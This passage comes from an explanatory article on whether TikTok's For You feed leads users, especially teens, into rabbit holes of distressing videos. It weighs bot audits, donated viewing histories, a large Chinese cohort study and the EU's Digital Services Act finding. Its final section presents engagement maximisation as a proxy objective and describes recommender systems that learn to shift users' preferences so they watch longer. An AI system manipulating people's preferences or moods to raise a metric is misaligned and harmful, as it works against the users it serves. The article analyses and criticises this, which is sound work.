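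Some users report that the controls don't work. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, told the Post that clicking "Not interested" no longer seemed to help, and she had to stop using the app for a while. Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results contradict such accounts. Their bots rejected a topic 200 videos in a row, which few people would do, and a statistically clear reduction may still leave more videos on the topic than a user can bear. But real users can replace an unwanted subject by watching something else they like, which the bots never did. TikTok has since added a "Manage Topics" menu for adjusting 12 subjects, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, mental health isn't among them.

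### How narrow is a rabbit hole?

The Journal defined a rabbit hole more clearly in a later test than in its 2021 video. In late 2023, its reporters ran eight bots that posed as 13-year-olds and lingered on videos about the war in Israel and Gaza. The Journal counted a bot as being in a rabbit hole when more than half of the videos in a rolling window, from 25 before the current video to 25 after it, were about the war. Five of the eight bots reached that point within 100 videos of the first one about the war, and two more did within 250.

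This was faster and more extreme than anything in the first phase of Kaplan's experiment. The war dominated the news that autumn, so war videos were unusually plentiful, and the article mentions no control accounts. But TikTok showed one account 57 other videos before the first one about the war, which suggests that an untouched feed didn't contain many.

TikTok said the experiment "in no way reflects the behaviors or experiences of real teens", who like, share, search, comment and follow. Teens do use the app in these ways, but doing so doesn't always widen a feed. A teenager who searches for war videos and follows the people who post them gives the system more evidence of the same interest than a bot that only lingers on them.

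The Journal's standard is also easier to meet than it sounds, because 26 war videos out of 51 are enough. The short-lived clusters in Masood's data suggest that some real users would meet it for a while, then move on. The Post's December article doesn't report how many of its users ever met it.

### What each method can isolate

Bот tests and donated data have different weaknesses. Researchers can give two bot accounts the same history, change one action and attribute any later difference to that action, provided they repeat the test often enough to rule out chance. They can't do this with histories donated by real users. If a third of someone's feed is about anxiety, the user may have sought the subject out, the system may have pushed it, or the user's choices and the system's recommendations may have reinforced each other.

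Donated histories are also incomplete, because TikTok's archive omits how long a user watched each video and whether they pressed "Not interested", according to iPhone in Canada. The Post therefore had to estimate viewing times, presumably from the gap between one video and the next, and couldn't have measured the effect of "Not interested", the control that worked best in Kaplan's experiment. The people who donate their histories are also unusual. When German media and researchers collected histories from 681 TikTok users, about 80 percent of the donors voted for the Green Party or the Left Party, as the Stuttgarter Zeitung acknowledged.

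Only real users' viewing histories can show how often people's feeds narrow, how long the narrowing lasts, and what mix of interests people bring to the app. A bot's designer has to invent that mix, and the bot's results depend on it. Bot audits also go out of date quickly, while a history donated by a user can cover months or years of use.

*PersonaAct* (2026) describes software agents that imitate the viewing patterns of particular people. The researchers ran these agents on Bilibili, Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. They measured the variety in the feeds on Bilibili, where it declined as the agents kept watching. How easily an agent could escape a narrow feed depended on the platform and on whose habits it was imitating.

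## Does it show that optimising for engagement harms people?

The argument that engagement optimisation harms people has four steps:

1. The recommender system shows each user the videos that it predicts will produce the most viewing, interaction and return visits.
2. Distressing videos can hold some people's attention.
3. The system therefore shows more distressing videos to people who linger on them.
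4. Seeing so many of these videos damages those people's mental health.

The Journal's bots tested only whether lingering on distressing videos brings more of them. The best evidence about what TikTok maximises came later, from the leaked document with the scoring formula. The bots couldn't show that distress holds attention, because the reporters had programmed kentucky_96 to stop on sad videos. They also couldn't show harm, because bots don't have moods that a feed could affect. Because kentucky_96 looked for the same hashtags at video 224 as at video 1, its history can't show whether a person's interest in sad videos would have grown.

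*Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* (Rainer and Beyens, 2026) analysed 210 English-language videos found by searching for symptoms of depression. Videos with emotional appeals or personal stories had more likes, comments, saves and shares in total. Diagnostic accuracy, which averaged only 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, made no detectable difference. But the study didn't measure watch time and compared depression videos only with one another, so it doesn't show that sad videos hold people longer than funny ones. The argument requires only that some people linger on sad videos, and the viewing histories that users donated to the Washington Post suggest that some do.

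### Later tests of exposure

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a test in France that resembled the Journal's but used three accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A researcher operated each account by hand for three to four hours, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else.

All three accounts saw sad videos within five minutes, before they had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, their feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Two accounts saw videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third saw them in under three hours. These feeds changed about as fast as kentucky_96's had in the Journal's test four years earlier. TikTok had announced more than three years before the new test that it was working on ways to break up such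 clusters.

Amnesty then ran 12 automated accounts, with help from Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University. Some replayed parts of one manual account's viewing history, while baseline accounts watched only harmless videos. The researchers collected 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any of them, so that measuring the feed wouldn't change it. They ran two accounts on each part of the history and combined the results.

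When 4.9 percent of the videos in the replayed history were sad ones that the account had watched, almost 13 percent of the new recommendations were sad. When the history contained 7.6 percent, 16 percent of the recommendations were sad. Amnesty International correctly concluded that the system multiplies the share of sad content, but this doesn't mean that TikTok favours sadness over other subjects. The original account had watched the sad videos twice and skipped most other subjects, so sad videos took up a larger share of its viewing time than of its feed. An account that did the same with cooking videos might have been shown a similar increase in cooking videos. The system responded less strongly to videos about self-harm and suicide.

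The automated accounts also saw distressing material much less often than the manual ones. Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4 percent of their recommendations. Amnesty says this is because some of the original videos had disappeared from TikTok before the replay, and because a real phone may send the company more information. Its reviewers also counted a video as sad only when they agreed on the label. With 12 accounts, all based on one person's viewing, the exact percentages are uncertain, as Amnesty acknowledges.

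When Amnesty asked TikTok in March 2025 what it had changed since an earlier Amnesty report in 2023, the company listed its well-being measures. Amnesty said most of them had already been in place in 2023. TikTok didn't comment on the new findings before publication. Its usual objection, that test accounts don't behave like real users, would apply here too, since few teenagers skip everything except sad videos. Amnesty points out that a real teenager would probably also like, save and comment on such videos, which would give the system more evidence.

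In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published "The Looks Trap", a test with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. The group's campaign page about the test, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, gives the main results. One account saw harmful videos about "looksmaxxing", which means trying to improve one's looks, sometimes by dangerous means, within eight minutes. Another saw suicide or self-harm content within five minutes. By the second hour, a quarter of the recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about the boys' bodies, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

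The 19-fold increase is hard to interpret because the campaign page doesn't give the starting number. A rise from one video to 19 would be alarming in a child's feed, but 19 videos would be a small fraction of several hours of viewing. The rule-breaking posts also point to a separate failure in moderation, since TikTok's moderators should have removed them regardless of what the ranking system predicted. Better moderation could reduce their number without changing what the system maximises.

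### Does the exposure harm people?

The largest recent study of short videos and mental health followed 10,048 people aged 10 to 18 in southern China from 2022 to 2024. Duan and colleagues published it in JAMA Pediatrics on 23 November 2026. They surveyed the participants once a year to find out who watched short videos for more than three hours a day and who showed "addictive use", such as struggling to stop. At the start, about 10 percent reported both.

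Children of the Digital Age's *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026), an article from an online-safety education group, summarises the results. Each additional yearly survey in which a participant reported both patterns went with a higher relative risk of every problem the researchers examined:

| Problem | Increase in relative risk |
|---|---|
| Behavioural difficulties | 66% |
| Suicide attempts | 63% |
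| Emotional difficulties | 47% |
| Self-injury | 33% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 26% |

These are relative increases in risk. About 4 percent of all participants reported a suicide attempt. An increase of 63 percent would raise a 4 percent risk to about 6.5 percent.

The study can't separate cause from correlation, because the researchers observed how much young people watched and didn't assign them to watch more or less. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of short form video use and suicidality*, the psychiatrist Joaquim Raduà said the relationship could run both ways. A teenager who feels unwell may turn to videos, and bullying or trouble at home could damage a teenager's mental health and also increase their viewing. Following people for three years helps show which problem came first, but it doesn't rule out a cause that the surveys missed.

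The study also relied on what participants said about themselves, and Nick Ballou of Imperial College London noted that people with depression tend to overestimate their use. Questionnaires on addictive use include questions about watching videos to relieve anxiety or depression. People who are already depressed will therefore score higher for addiction, so the questions create part of the link between the two.

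Some participants went from both patterns to neither. Compared with people who had never reported either, they no longer had a significantly higher risk of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury. But their relative risk was still 63 percent higher for emotional difficulties and 120 percent higher for behavioural ones. Heavy viewing may have done lasting damage, or these young people may have had difficulties all along.

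Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't settle the argument about rabbit holes, because the researchers asked how much people watched and how hard they found it to stop, but didn't record what the videos were about. A teenager who watched four hours of football clips and one who watched four hours of videos about despair both counted as heavy viewers. The study therefore bears more on whether apps keep people watching for too long than on whether a feed like kentucky_96's makes them ill.

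Individual cases are more closely tied to the content people watched. Maëlle, an 18-year-old whom Amnesty interviewed, joined TikTok in early 2021 for funny videos while she was struggling after being bullied at school. A song about the singer's dark moments kept appearing. After she took an interest in the lyrics, her feed filled with videos about depression and self-harm. Her account fits all four steps, but she was already struggling, so nobody can know how she would have fared with a different feed.

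Amnesty also cites the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. A coroner found that social media had contributed to her suicide. Of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months, about 13 percent, or roughly 11 a day, concerned suicide, depression or self-harm. The coroner could examine her circumstances far more closely than survey researchers can, but the finding concerns one girl and a different app. It does suggest that 93 percent, the figure in the Journal's test, is too high a threshold for concern, since a much more varied feed might harm a vulnerable person.

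TikTok may have better evidence than any outsider. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. One member of that group, 16-year-old Chase Nasca, had watched a run of videos about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide in February 2022. His death can't show what the changes would have done for him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing the two groups' well-being would avoid the main weakness of the Chinese study, because differences in users' earlier lives would largely cancel out. However, TikTok may have tracked only viewing and interaction, not well-being.

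### How officials have used the evidence

American officials mostly responded to the Journal's later reports on minors, as the House subcommittee did in its letter of November 2021. In March 2022, a group of state attorneys general began investigating how TikTok kept young people on the app and what harm this might do. Their investigation examined many of the same issues as the Journal's, though the Journal may not have prompted it. The states could also demand internal documents, which the Journal's bots could not obtain. Lawsuits followed in October 2024, including the Kentucky complaint that revealed employees' own experiments with sad feeds.

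The European Union has gone furthest. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, its executive arm, announced a preliminary finding that the For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, and that endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

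The Commission's statement doesn't mention the Journal. Martin reports that officials said they had used TikTok's internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. This avoids the problem with the rule-breaking posts in "The Looks Trap", because moderators had no reason to remove these videos and any harm would have to come from repetition.

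The Commission found that TikTok had failed to assess properly how its algorithm might lead people into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards didn't work well enough. Both findings concern risk, so the Commission can win the case without proving that the feed made a particular person ill or settling the question of cause that the Chinese study left open.

TikTok conceded part of this reasoning in its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video follows the rules. It rated the wider category of risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It cited its removal of videos that broke its rules as evidence for the lower rating. Isola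 objects that these removals don't show whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

The Commission also said that TikTok's controls may not be enough to change a feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. Officials told reporters that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while. In Kaplan's 2026 experiment, the button was more effective, but his bots pressed it on every relevant video in a run of 200. Someone who presses it occasionally and watches some of the videos might well get the Commission's result. Outsiders can't check that result, because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret to prevent companies from gaming them.

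Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release, lists the changes the Commission wants. TikTok should rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would have stopped the Journal's experiment from working as it did, since kentucky_96 gave the system few other signals. It wouldn't prevent every rabbit hole, because the TikTok employee who reached a "negative" filter bubble in 20 minutes did so after following sad accounts, which is an explicit signal.

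TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company can now inspect the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If its final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

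Two other preliminary findings from the same proceedings are pending. One concerns the protection of minors. The other, announced in February in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

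### The feed as a proxy objective

AI safety researchers use feeds like TikTok's as an everyday example of a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. Viewing time is easy to measure and often rises when people enjoy themselves, but it also rises when someone can't look away from a video that makes them feel worse. A system that measures only viewing time has no way to separate the two cases.

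Jonathan Stray and colleagues applied this idea to recommender systems in *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021). They described cases in which companies had changed their systems to serve values such as well-being or factual accuracy. The companies usually dealt with one problem at a time and seldom involved users. TikTok's attempts to break up clusters of sad videos fit that pattern, since the company added a safeguard for certain subjects but kept the system's main goal.

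A study of Twitter provides direct evidence that what users engage with can differ from what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and asked users about the tweets in each. The ranking amplified angry and hostile political tweets, and users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose for them. The Journal used bots, so it couldn't ask users whether they regretted what they had watched. Its results are consistent with the claim that viewing time is the wrong objective, but supporting that claim requires evidence from people.

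Some writers make the stronger claim that such systems learn to change their users. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can succeed either by finding what a user likes to click on or by changing the user's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. It can change preferences without understanding people, simply by repeating whatever has produced more clicks in the long run.

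Whether a system gains from changing people depends on how far ahead it counts rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user watches a comedy clip for 20 seconds and a sad clip for 15, but each sad clip makes the user watch the next one for a second longer, up to 30 seconds. A system that picks each video for its own viewing time will always show comedy, and 100 clips will produce 2,000 seconds of viewing. A system that maximises the total over 100 clips will show sad clips from the start and get 2,880 seconds, because it loses some viewing time on the early clips but gains more on the later ones.

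*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Russell and colleagues, found in simulations that systems trained for long-term engagement could learn to shift users' preferences. The researchers could reduce this by penalising shifts beyond what they considered safe. They had designed the simulated users' tastes to change, so the results show how such a system could behave but don't establish how TikTok's does.

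The Journal's test doesn't support the stronger claim. Kentucky_96 responded to sad videos the same way throughout, so a system would have gained nothing by trying to change it. The leaked formula is also inconclusive. It scores each video by the user's predicted reactions to it, which looks like the short-sighted system in the example. But TikTok's stated goals included bringing users back, and its engineers could favour whichever weights did that best over several weeks. The feed might then end up changing people without any person or part of the software having planned it.

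A sceptic can object that none of this is a failure of AI, because TikTok wanted people to watch for longer and return more often, and it built a system that achieved this. On this view, the feed shows business incentives conflicting with users' interests, much as a cigarette company's do, and is little evidence of machines escaping human control. The Commission official who told reporters that the investigation was "addressing a business model" described the problem similarly.

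The reply is that engagement can be the wrong proxy for users even if it suits the company, and that it didn't entirely suit TikTok. The company said in 2021 that clusters of sad videos could be a problem, and has since listed them as a risk. Its system kept producing them because they resulted from maximising engagement. This is a modest version of what AI safety researchers worry about, in which a system optimises for a measured goal in ways its owners say they don't want.

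The objection still holds against any claim that TikTok lost control. The company could change the weights in its formula, and it was able to give a safeguard to most users while withholding it from a tenth of them. If the feed kept supplying distressing videos, that was partly because TikTok chose how much viewing time it would give up to prevent this.
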